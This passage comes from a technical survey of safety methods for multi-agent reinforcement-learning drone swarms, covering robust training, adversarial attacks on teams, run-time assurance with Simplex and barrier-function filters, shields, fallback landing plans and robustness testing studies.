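$S$ is the true traffic picture, $\Xi$ is the false one, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the teacher. The invariance penalty $L_{\text{inv}}$ keeps the drone's decisions similar whether its observations are accurate or false. The anchor penalty keeps its decisions close to the teacher's when observations are accurate.

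The policy needs both the invariance penalty and the anchor penalty. A drone could satisfy the invariance penalty perfectly by ignoring its observations and always holding its speed. When Zongo and colleagues removed the anchor, the drones had many near-collisions even with accurate data. With only the anchor, the drones did well at low corruption rates, but their performance fell sharply above about 50 per cent.

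The invariance penalty also leads to a bound. If $L_{\text{inv}}$ is at most $B$, and no action's expected total reward is larger than $Q_{\max}$ in size, the expected loss from false observations is at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

The bound is proportional to the corruption rate $R$, but it is useful only if the policy's decisions barely change. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.35$, it allows a loss of about 0.49 times $Q_{\max}$ when $B = 0.0001$, but 4.9 times $Q_{\max}$ when $B = 0.01$, which is more than the team could possibly lose. The bound also limits lost reward, not the number of collisions, so the evidence that the method is safe has to come from the simulations.

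In 100 simulated episodes, the robust policy kept near-collisions close to zero until about 35 per cent of observations were false, a fairly modest improvement on the ordinary policy, which did so up to about 25 per cent. The difference was larger when 95 per cent of observations were false, with roughly 5 near-collisions per episode for the robust policy and about 18 for the ordinary one. With accurate observations, the two were about equally safe.

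The most important assumption is that each second's error is independent of the last. At a corruption rate of 35 per cent, the chance that ten given observations in a row are all false is about 1 in 36,000, so a drone can usually correct a bad decision a second or two later. But real spoofing tends to produce smooth errors that persist, and Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as errors last longer.

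The study also compared its policy only with an ordinary one. Training with random position errors is much simpler and might have done as well. The simulation had no late or lost messages, though a drone with false positions may well have communication problems too.

### Disturbing the teammates that help

A team can often cope with one failing member because the others compensate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that disrupts this help. It replaces one agent's action with the action that most lowers the team's estimated value, then does the same over the next few steps to the teammates most likely to respond.

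To find those teammates, the algorithm calculates how much the first agent's bad action would change each teammate's scores for its own possible actions, then targets the teammates whose scores would change most. Another network predicts the next 20 steps, so that the attack is more likely to start when it would do the most damage.

Something similar can happen without an attacker. If a drone loses track of its position in a jammed area and others fly in to help, they may lose track of theirs too.

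Lee and colleagues tested the attack on QMIX teams in six StarCraft battles. In a battle where the team had eight units, one attack that lasted four steps and replaced at most ten individual actions cut the win rate from 97.6 to 11.4 per cent.

Their defence, WALL, trains the team under Wolfpack attacks. The table compares it with other kinds of training by average win rate over the six battles. In the column for varied single-agent attacks, the attackers come from several training runs and disturb one agent at a time. ROMANCE trains against attacks of that kind.

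| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Varied single-agent attacks | Wolfpack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| With random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| With one learned attacker | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

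WALL came first in every column and did not lower the win rate when there were no attacks. It even beat ROMANCE against the kind of attack ROMANCE trains on. In one battle that Lee and colleagues examined, the other units had learned to protect those under attack.

Training against random attacks prepared teams for the Wolfpack attack better than training with ERNIE, ROMANCE or a single learned attacker. The random attacks disturbed any agent at any time, so they may have covered more of the situations that Wolfpack creates than a more sophisticated search for the worst case did.

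The most harmful training attack did not produce the best team. Teams trained with WALL learned more when the attack chose its first target at random than when it always chose the most damaging one, because they met more varied situations. In the eight-unit battle, targeting three helpers worked best, while targeting four disrupted the team so much that it learned less.

The Wolfpack attackers in the tests came from separate training runs, but they used the same method as the attackers in WALL's training. A fairer comparison with the repaired Go programs would need a new kind of attack aimed at WALL. UNIST, the researchers' university, also says that WALL-trained agents keep working despite communication delays and inaccurate sensors. The win rates above are only indirect evidence for this claim, because in those battles the attacker replaced the units' actions.

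### Disturbances outside the set

Choosing a large uncertainty set out of caution can make a team almost useless. Suppose drones must stay at least 5 metres apart. If each drone's reported position may be wrong by 5 metres, their reported spacing has to be at least 15 metres, and each drone needs nine times as much area as it would if positions were exact. If errors can reach 60 metres, the spacing has to be 125 metres, which takes 625 times as much area. A policy trained for errors that large might learn to keep most of the drones on the ground to maintain that spacing.

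Measurements, such as the urban position errors that Zongo and colleagues used, help to set limits on the disturbances used in training. But records of past errors are of little use for predicting what an attacker might do or faults that have not happened yet, and robustness to the training disturbances may not carry over to others.

Limiting each error is also not enough, because a shared cause can give every drone the same error. If a designer trains ten drones with independent position errors, each equally likely to point east or west, all ten errors point the same way only once in 512 draws on average. The designer could include shared and lasting errors in training, but only those they anticipate.

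Some disturbances are too strong for any policy. More training would not have given the drones in the Melbourne show more lift.

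## Operating envelopes, safety filters and fallback modes

Training cannot cover every disturbance, so designers often put a second, much simpler program between the learned policy and the motors. This program changes any command from the policy that would be dangerous. If that isn't enough, a fallback mode such as hovering or landing takes over. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

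Crewed aircraft already use run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 during a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that it was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system needed no information about what was wrong with the pilot, so the same approach can work when a neural network is flying.

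### Switching before it is too late

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller (here, this would be the learned policy), a simpler controller that keeps the vehicle safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers have to prove that the simpler controller and the decision module are safe, but not the policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also don't have to repeat the proof when they change the policy.

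The decision module has to switch before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the vehicle can still avoid every future violation with the brakes and thrust it has. For a vehicle at distance $s$ from a wall with maximum braking $a$, the highest safe speed is

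$$v = \sqrt{2as}.$$

A drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop before hitting an obstacle 10 metres away if it approaches at no more than 10 metres per second. At 5 metres away, the limit is 7.1 metres per second.

Few real vehicles have such a simple formula. The monitor can instead simulate an escape at every step:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
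3. From there, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.
4. If the manoeuvre avoids every obstacle and ends in a state that the drone can maintain, the command goes through. Otherwise, the drone starts its backup manoeuvre immediately.

The drone always has an escape because the monitor checked one at the previous step. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so its escape manoeuvre might end with it circling safely. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace the proof that the backup controller is safe. Their case studies include groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

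### How far apart drones must fly

These proofs hold only within an operating envelope, the stated limits on wind, speed, spacing, area and sensor quality. The limits depend on one another, and spacing is one example.

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 10 metres per second each. They brake at 5 metres per second squared and take half a second to react. Each needs 10 metres to stop and covers another 5 while it reacts. With 1 metre of clearance and a possible position error of $e$ metres for each drone, the required spacing is

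$$2\left(\frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} + 10 \times 0.5\right) + 1 + 2e = 31 + 2e \text{ metres}.$$

In a flat formation, the number of drones that fit in an area falls with the square of the spacing. The last column of the table shows how fast the drones could fly if they stayed 31 metres apart instead of spreading out.

| Position error of each drone | Required spacing | Drones per area, compared with perfect positions | Top speed at 31 m spacing |
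|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 31 m | 100% | 10 m/s |
| 5 m | 41 m | 57% | 7.8 m/s |
| 30 m | 91 m | 12% | None is safe |
| 60 m | 151 m | 4% | None is safe |

Once the error reaches 15 metres, two drones that report a spacing of 31 metres might be only 1 metre apart, so they should not move towards each other. Zongo and colleagues point out that errors of that size occur among tall buildings.

Wind also increases the spacing drones need. If holding position in a gust leaves a drone with half its braking power, the required spacing rises from 31 to 51 metres, assuming the drones' positions are known exactly. A designer who sets wind and spacing limits separately could therefore approve an unsafe combination. Limits also don't protect anyone if the crew cannot tell when the swarm has exceeded them, as happened with the wind limit at Docklands.

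Some limits apply to the swarm as a whole. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) tested a cap on the total data four drones could transmit. In 400 simulated missions, a monitor that added up all four drones' noisy measurements separated the missions that broke the cap from the others with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A monitor on any single drone scored 0.50.

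The central monitor also failed when one drone's reports stopped arriving, because the total fell and the mission appeared to be within its cap. Tracking which reports were missing fixed this by letting the monitor return "unknown" instead of "safe".

### Correcting a command with a barrier function

Simplex replaces the policy's command entirely. A safety filter can make a smaller change, and the usual tool for calculating it is a control barrier function. This is a number $h$ that is positive while the vehicles are safe and reaches zero at the limit. For two drones at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ that must stay at least $D$ apart, a simple choice is

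$$h = \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert^2 - D^2.$$

The filter then requires

$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When the drones are far apart, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit, it may fall only slowly. Under this rule $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the ones closest to what the policies proposed. In the version that Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) describe in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, a pair of drones solves

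$$\min_{u_1, u_2}\ \lVert u_1 - u_1^{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 + \lVert u_2 - u_2^{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0.$$

Both drones do the same calculation and arrive at the same answer, and each carries out its own part.

Take two simple vehicles that can change velocity instantly. They are 10 metres apart, must stay 6 metres apart and use $\alpha = 0.5$. Then $h = 100 - 36 = 64$. If the gap closes at $c$ metres per second, $h$ changes at a rate of $-2 \times 10 \times c = -20c$, so the condition becomes

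$$-20c + 0.5 \times 64 \ge 0, \qquad c \le 1.6.$$

The policies output actions that would fly each vehicle towards the other at 2 metres per second, closing the gap at 4 metres per second. The limit is 1.6, so the smallest correction slows each vehicle to 0.8. Any sideways motion is left unchanged, because at that moment sideways motion does not affect the distance between the vehicles. A tenth of a second later the vehicles are 9.84 metres apart, and the limit on the closing speed has fallen to 1.55.

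If one vehicle does not follow the rule and keeps approaching at 2 metres per second, the other has to back away at 0.4 metres per second. A vehicle therefore has to depart much further from its planned motion when its neighbour may not follow the rule.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how early the filter acts. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter would let the vehicles close at up to 6.4 metres per second, so it would not yet change the proposed commands. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit would be 0.32 metres per second. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) found that values from 0.1 to 10 made little difference in simulations with one type of vehicle. At 0.01, fewer vehicles reached their destinations, and at 100, more collided because they approached too fast for their limited acceleration to correct.

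### Barrier functions for larger teams

Each drone in a crowd must satisfy a separate safety condition for every neighbour, and a good barrier function is hard to write by hand when the vehicles have complicated dynamics. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to compute a barrier value from a drone's surroundings and another to choose commands that satisfy the barrier condition. They trained the networks with only 8 agents but tested them with up to 1,024.

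The safety rate, which is the share of agents that never collide, stayed above 80 per cent with more than 1,000 agents, so up to a fifth of them may have hit something. These tests were severe because they packed more and more agents into a fixed area. In two simpler settings with more room, over 98 per cent of agents reached their destinations without a collision, even among 128 obstacles.

The comparison shows a trade-off between safety and reaching destinations. Hand-written barriers with $\alpha = 0.1$ were about as safe as the learned ones, but many agents never reached their destinations. An ordinary learned team without barriers nearly always reached its destinations, but had many more collisions in crowded areas.

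Zhang and colleagues also flew six small quadrotors that had to swap places, and none collided in 32 trials. But the drones relied on a laptop to calculate their commands and on base stations in the room for their positions. More fundamentally, the barrier is itself a neural network, and the researchers acknowledge that formally verifying that it always keeps the drones safe is difficult and perhaps impossible. A learned barrier may work well in practice, but it doesn't provide the simple, proven layer that run-time assurance is supposed to add.

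Choi and colleagues keep the proof by limiting it to pairs of vehicles. They compute in advance, for every relative position and speed, how far apart two vehicles could stay if both manoeuvred as well as their speed and acceleration limits allow. The barrier function is that distance minus the required one. In flight, each vehicle's filter handles its most urgent neighbour, and the learned policy is meant to keep several vehicles from getting close at once.

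To teach the policy this, the researchers left the filter off for the first half of training, then switched it on and gradually increased the required distance. This gave the policy time to learn its task before the filter restricted its actions. They also penalised a vehicle for approaching others when more than one was already nearby.

With the filter, all eight quadrotors in a simulation reached their goals and stayed the required distance apart. With two other safety methods, drones were too close at about 9 per cent of the recorded moments. In a test with three real drones flying through two shared waypoints, a policy trained with the filter finished in 12.95 seconds, while one trained without it took 25.29 seconds. The second policy also flew with the filter on, and the filter kept one of its drones away from a crowded waypoint, so the drone had to go round again.

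Simulated air taxis were a harder test because they cannot stop in mid-air. When eight merged into one route, near-collisions occurred in 0.021 per cent of moments with the method, compared with 0.055 per cent for a policy trained without safety measures. At a crossing with 16 air taxis, the method reduced the average travel time from 987 to 661 seconds, but the near-collision rate barely changed, from 0.058 to 0.056 per cent. Near-collisions still occurred in both scenarios even though every filter was working as designed.

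### Shields for discrete choices

When agents choose from a short list of actions, a shield can serve the same purpose as a barrier function. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) builds a shield from a rough model of the environment and a rule such as "two agents must never occupy the same square". The method finds every state from which the team can obey the rule forever. If a joint action would take the team outside that set, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

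In one simulation, four agents had to cross one another's paths. Over 20,000 training episodes, they collided 14,419 times without shields and never with them. The unshielded team earned more reward, partly because the shields made the agents travel more slowly or less directly.

A single shield for the whole team soon becomes too large to compute. In their grid worlds, the researchers could not build one for more than two agents, so they divided the map into blocks and gave each block its own shield. An agent needs permission from the shields on both sides to cross a border between blocks, which can cause delays. Some methods save computation by checking only a fixed number of steps ahead, but *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that this does not guarantee lasting safety. For example, a move can pass a five-step check and still make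 a collision unavoidable on the sixth step.

Giving each agent its own shield can also leave agents stuck. Suppose two drones are on opposite sides of a gap that only one can pass through at a time. If each has no guarantee that the other will stay back, both shields must block entry, and neither drone gets through.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with guarantees that each drone's shield enforces and the other shields can rely on. If the second drone's shield keeps it out of the gap, the first drone's shield can allow entry. A computer checks each set of guarantees as a whole before training, and the team then learns which of the approved sets earns the most reward. In the largest problems, the search covered up to 12,001 sets and approved up to 390.

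The approach worked in six simulated environments, including three where the safety rule could not be split into independent shields. But the guarantee holds only if every agent sticks to its agreed behavior. If a drone's shield fails or an attacker takes control of the drone, it may enter the gap when its partner's safety depends on it waiting.

### Where the guarantees fail

A filter that uses a false position can allow a collision. In the worked example, the vehicles could approach each other at 1.6 metres per second because they appeared to be 10 metres apart. If they were actually 6 metres apart, they were already at the limit and should not have moved any closer. Zongo and colleagues give this as a reason to train a robust policy instead. They argue that barrier methods often need accurate positions, known dynamics and sometimes central coordination, and that drones lose accurate positions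 when satellite positioning becomes unreliable.

Barrier functions can allow for position errors if the designer knows how large the errors might be. The filter then has to choose a command that is safe for every true position consistent with the reported one. If each vehicle's position may be off by 1 metre, the vehicles might be only 8 metres apart, so the limit on the closing speed falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times (8^2 - 6^2)}{2 \times 8} = 0.875 \text{ metres per second}.$$

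If each may be off by 2 metres, they have to stop approaching. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested a more general method of this kind on a Segway that estimated its state with a camera, and found it more robust than an ordinary barrier. The weak point is the assumed error, because such methods guarantee safety under a known bound, as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes. A receiver's data sheet may give a bound for ordinary errors, but not for an attack.

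Unknown dynamics cause similar problems. If a gust pushes the two vehicles together at 1 metre per second, the filter has to limit their own closing speed to 0.6 metres per second instead of 1.6. A designer can subtract the strongest expected gust in advance, but the proof no longer applies if the wind is stronger than expected.

Even an accurate filter can act too late when thrust is limited. Suppose two drones must stay 6 metres apart and are flying at each other from 12 metres apart, each at 10 metres per second. The simple distance-based $h$ is positive, but they would need 20 metres to stop. A better barrier function includes speed and braking power, as the pairwise method of Choi and colleagues does. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) let their controller violate the barrier condition,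 with a penalty, when it has no alternative. They show that limited braking makes part of this violation unavoidable, however large the penalty, and they add a larger safety margin to absorb it. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles limited thrust and position errors together by keeping a safe backup manoeuvre available for both the true and estimated states.

Sometimes no command satisfies every condition in the filter, for example when one neighbour forces a drone to move right and another forces it to move left. Choi and colleagues describe an air taxi that was safe with respect to each of two others considered separately but could not avoid both. Reachability researchers call a region of such states a "leaky corner", and finding these regions for a large group remains an open problem. Choi and colleagues give priority to the most urgent pair. This is sensible,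 but the filter then ignores the other neighbours for the moment, so their proof covers pairs of vehicles and not the whole group.

A filter can also cause deadlock, in which the vehicles avoid collisions but stop before reaching their goals. In the worked example, if each vehicle's destination lay behind the other, both would slow down as they approached the 6-metre limit and stop there indefinitely. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows that these deadlocks occur exactly at the edge of the safe set, where the pull towards the goal and the push away from the neighbours cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that deadlocks are why fewer of their agents reached their goals in crowded conditions.

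Priorities can break the tie by making one drone yield more than the other. Rostomyan and colleagues build such priorities into the filter and give conditions under which the priorities rule out deadlock. These priorities are flexible, so a high-priority drone still gives way to some extent, which matters if the drone that was supposed to yield has failed.

### Fallback modes for a whole swarm

When a filter can no longer keep a drone within its envelope, the drone needs a fallback mode. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes several for search-and-rescue drones. A monitor on separate hardware checks each drone's navigation, propulsion and communication. The drone lands if its satellite positioning is poor, returns to base if it loses its link, and limits its speed if it has a motor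 fault or low battery. The monitor also reports the drone's condition to the rest of the swarm, which takes over its tasks.

Separate hardware matters because a crash in the swarm software could otherwise disable the monitor too. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) argues that any software safety layer is vulnerable to attack, so it puts the final safeguard outside the digital system.

The monitor has to act quickly. Giacomossi and colleagues give a formula for how long a drone with a motor fault takes to tilt by 30 degrees, beyond which it may be impossible to control. For their example, a 10-kilogram drone with six rotors, this takes about 93 milliseconds. Their design allows the monitor 100 milliseconds, which would be slightly too slow in that case. They also calculate that the monitor would have to catch more than 99.91 per cent of critical faults to meet their target of fewer than one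 uncontrolled crash per 10 million flight hours. These figures come from a design that nobody has yet built or flown.

The rules make sense when one drone has a fault and the others can carry on without it. But a jammer would give every drone the same fault, so they would all land at the same time. If it also blocked their links, one rule would require each drone to land and another would require it to return. Landing has to take priority, because a drone without a position cannot find its way home.

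A shared fault therefore calls for a plan that the drones receive before takeoff. Suppose ten drones lose contact with their operator but still have accurate positions. Their landing area has room for one at a time, and each landing takes 15 seconds. The plan might look like this:

| Drone | Waiting height | Starts to land after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 0 seconds |
| 2 | 23 m | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 26 m | 30 seconds |
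| … | … | … |
| 10 | 47 m | 135 seconds |

The lowest drone lands first, so no drone descends through another's layer. If each altimeter may be wrong by up to 1 metre, layers 3 metres apart still leave at least 1 metre between the drones. Real drones would need wider spacing because their rotors push air down onto the aircraft below. The drones should fly in these layers from the start, because if they all changed height at the moment of failure, their paths would cross.

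If each drone times its landing from when it notices the fault, one that notices 20 seconds late will land in another's slot. Synchronizing the drones' clocks before takeoff and assigning each drone fixed landing times on the shared clock can prevent this without any messages during the emergency.

Such a plan also limits the size of the swarm. With one landing place, the last of 500 drones would start its descent after more than two hours, long after its battery had run out. With 50, it would start after 135 seconds. The number of emergency landing places and the battery reserve therefore belong in the operating envelope.

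Waiting is much riskier if the drones can no longer measure their positions, because their estimates drift further every second. Landing straight down, one layer at a time starting with the lowest, would be better if the ground beneath them is open.

If position quality declines gradually, the swarm can adapt before it has to land. According to the spacing table, it has two options when the position error rises from 0 to 5 metres. It can widen the spacing between drones from 31 to 41 metres, but in a square of 100 drones, those on each edge would have to move 45 metres outwards. Or it can slow from 10 to 7.8 metres per second, which takes less than half a second of braking. The safer course would be to slow down first and then spread out while positions are still accurate enough to do so safely.

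Drones that lose their coordinator may also be able to continue for a while. *LAEI* (Park, Jung and Kim, 2026) describes a swarm in which a larger "mothership" assigns destinations and each drone steers itself. If the mothership's messages stop, the drones keep following their last valid assignments. This avoids an unnecessary landing during a short gap, but the assignments become less useful as conditions change. The evidence so far comes from simulations, mainly with five drones moving in two dimensions.

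### Entering and leaving a fallback mode

A single threshold can make a drone switch back and forth between modes. Suppose each drone slows down whenever its estimated position error exceeds 5 metres. If the estimate alternates between 4.9 and 5.1 metres, the drone will brake and accelerate repeatedly, and neighbours with slightly different estimates will do so at different times.

Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a fallback mode prevent this. The drones might slow down when the error exceeds 5 metres and speed up again only after it has stayed below 3 metres for ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if it stays with the backup controller until it meets a release condition like this. Park and colleagues use a set margin, like the one described earlier for feints, to prevent repeated swaps of destinations.

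In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the backup controller keeps control forever once it takes over. This prevents rapid switching between controllers, but one brief fault can end a mission. Their version returns control to the neural network when it is safe, and uses the incident to retrain the network. Retraining in flight would be risky for a swarm, because a drone's policy would start to differ from the one its teammates had trained with.

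The members of a swarm should usually enter and leave a fallback mode together. For example, all the drones might slow down once three of them report poor position estimates. A drone that has lost its link cannot take part in such a decision, so it needs its own rule that is compatible with whatever the others do. Giacomossi and colleagues require drones to authenticate their health reports, but this does not stop a compromised drone from sending false ones.

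### The cost of caution

Every margin in these calculations uses up space or time. If a delivery company plans for 30-metre position errors and they are usually 3 metres, most of the space between its drones is usually wasted. Planning for 3 metres recovers that space, but the company's filters can then allow collisions when the error reaches 30 metres.

Safety limits can be less restrictive when a system has better information. For example, a swarm that measures how accurately it knows its position can keep a wide spacing only when that accuracy is poor. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Simplex. The researchers point out that Simplex can give the main controller only as much freedom as engineers have certified for the backup. Their system chooses among several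 backup controllers and works out a safe region for the current conditions, so the main controller can stay in charge for longer. In their tests, the system remained safe when they introduced faults.

An opponent can also exploit caution directly. If a swarm lands whenever its positions become unreliable, someone who wants to stop it only has to make them unreliable, without crashing or deceiving a single drone. Suppose interference lasts five seconds and occurs 12 times an hour. The effect depends heavily on the fallback mode:

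| Response to each disturbance | Working time lost per hour |
|---|---|
| Land, then take ten minutes to relaunch | All of it |
| Hover until signals have been good for 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Fly at half speed until signals have been good for 20 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

A swarm that responds to interference by slowing down, then stopping, and only then landing gives an opponent much less reason to interfere. An independent source of position helps even more because the swarm may not need its fallback mode. But the swarm can keep flying slowly only if its remaining sensors can keep the drones apart, and an opponent who interferes for long enough can still force it to land.

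Safety filters have a similar weakness. In the worked example, a vehicle had to back away at 0.4 metres per second when its neighbour did not slow down. An intruder could exploit this response by flying straight at a patrol drone to push it away from the area it is guarding, even though every correction is safe. The drone's policy could learn to step aside and return instead of retreating in a straight line, and other patrol drones could cover the gap. If the drone held its position, the two aircraft could collide and fall, so over a crowd it should give way even if the intruder gets past.

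## What tests can and cannot show

Robust training, safety filters and fallback modes each protect against particular problems, so designers have to test the whole system to find out which problems remain. A team that does very well in one test can still fail another.

Early tests usually tried one kind of attack. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried three. They falsified the agents' observations, turned one agent into a traitor and, in a separate test, reversed the sign of the largest 10 per cent of rewards during training. The table shows the win rates on two StarCraft maps, with 32 games per test.

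| Team | No attack | False observations | Traitor | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 5 units | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO, 5 units | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| QMIX, 11 units | 100% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| MAPPO, 11 units | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

The five-unit MAPPO team lost every game with a traitor, but it might have seemed fairly robust if tested only with false observations. Teams trained with reversed rewards learned to run away, because hitting the enemy normally brought the largest rewards.

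### A study of 82,620 experiments

Li and colleagues tested 13 disturbances. They combined 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and five random seeds, which implies about 3,060 trained teams. They evaluated each team once with no disturbance, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times for recovery afterwards. These 27 evaluations per team make 82,620 experiments.

The teams learned with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. They worked in four environments:

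| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor swarm | 6 | Hold formation, avoid obstacles, fly through another group |
| Robot hands | 6 | Push, stack, turn and catch objects |
| Traffic | 3 | Set traffic lights or keep cars at safe distances |
| Power grid | 3 | Keep the voltage steady with 6 to 38 solar installations |

All four environments that Li and colleagues call "real-world" are simulators. Two model real robots, and the other two draw on traffic and power data. The researchers tested traffic lights on an artificial grid and left out the task that used Monaco's real road network because its junctions differ too much from one another.

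Of the thirteen disturbances, six altered the agents' observations and six altered their actions. The errors were random, computed one step at a time, or produced by an attacker that had learned to do lasting harm. Each kind affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly. For the thirteenth disturbance, the researchers ran each team 50 times in altered surroundings and took the worst result. In the quadrotor tasks, the changes included the number and size of obstacles but not the wind, which brought down the Melbourne swarm.

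### Why one good score does not predict another

Teams that cooperated well in normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances did more damage. A designer can therefore prepare for a slightly noisy sensor largely by training a better team, but can't rely on normal performance to predict how the team will handle a severe failure.

Robustness to false observations also poorly predicted robustness to disturbed actions or changed surroundings. Teams that coped with small errors in every agent did not always cope with a large error in one. For example, if every drone keeps a 3-metre margin, the swarm can tolerate 1-metre errors in all its positions. The margin is little help if one drone's position is wrong by 10 metres, so the others have to recognise that its reports are unreliable.

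Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generalise between kinds of disturbance. Their statistical test supports a slightly weaker claim, that results for different kinds agree significantly less than results for the same kind, so some protection may still carry over. For example, the EIR-MAPPO teams described earlier trained with hostile teammates and also coped with some false observations, although Li and colleagues cite the method as still vulnerable to such observations.

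The choice of algorithm involves a similar trade-off. MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, probably because it adds random noise to its own actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were false. Li and colleagues credit the central critic in MAPPO and HAPPO, but MADDPG has one too, so this explanation seems incomplete.

The study applied each of its 13 disturbances separately, but real faults often occur together. A jammer can cut off a drone's position signal and its radio link at the same moment. Testing combinations would take far more work, because 13 disturbances form 78 pairs.

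### Training settings and the size of the gains

Li and colleagues also varied 15 training settings, one at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

Early stopping was among the most reliable improvements. A team's ordinary performance often levels off while its robustness keeps changing, so the last version may not be the best. The researchers kept the version with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience. On average, this raised cooperation by 2.85 per cent, robustness by 13.62 per cent and resilience by 2.48 per cent. Part of the gain may come from using the same kinds of disturbance to choose a version and to grade it, so a fairer test would grade it on disturbances not used in the choice.

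A higher learning rate for the critic also helped. The policy learns from the critic's estimates, so training is more stable if the critic adjusts faster than the policy.

Parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, was harmful on average, though it helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs. In further tests with MAPPO, giving agents separate networks lowered the reward from 18.6 to 11.6 in a small StarCraft battle, but raised it from about 19,300 to 28,300 when the agents controlled different joints of a simulated running robot. Li and colleagues count the quadrotors among the teams with specialised roles, for which sharing works less well, so identical aircraft may still need different policies.

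When the researchers used the best settings for each task, cooperation rose by an average of 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent. Cooperation here means the team's reward without a disturbance, while robustness and resilience have the meanings given earlier. The study measures changes from the default settings as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}},$$

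where each $R$ is a reward. If an untrained team earns 20 points under a disturbance and default training raises that to 120, a gain of 34.78 per cent brings it to about 155. It does not mean 34.78 per cent fewer crashes.

These averages are optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they reported. But the same settings also improved teams trained with ERNIE, so a designer can combine tuning with robust training. The gains are also large enough that when a carefully tuned new defence beats an untuned rival, the tuning may explain the difference.

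### Searching for failures

Random testing starts a team in randomly chosen situations and counts how often it fails. When failures are rare, most runs find no failures. Search-based testing uses earlier results to choose situations where failure is more likely.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a genetic algorithm to search for bad starting positions:

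1. It runs the team from 200 random sets of positions.
2. It picks the two sets that led to the lowest rewards.
3. It mixes them to make 200 new sets and changes some positions at random.
4. It runs the team from the new sets and repeats the process.

They also added a filter called DisQ, which skips unpromising starts without running them. Agents that share a reward should predict roughly the same total. If one predicts 100 points and its teammate predicts 20, at least one is wrong, and they may fail to coordinate. DisQ keeps only the roughly 10% of starts where these predictions differ most.

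The table shows the share of completed runs that failed. A run counts as a failure if its reward is about as low as those of the worst 5 per cent of random runs, so a failure is not necessarily a collision.

| Task | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guides listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
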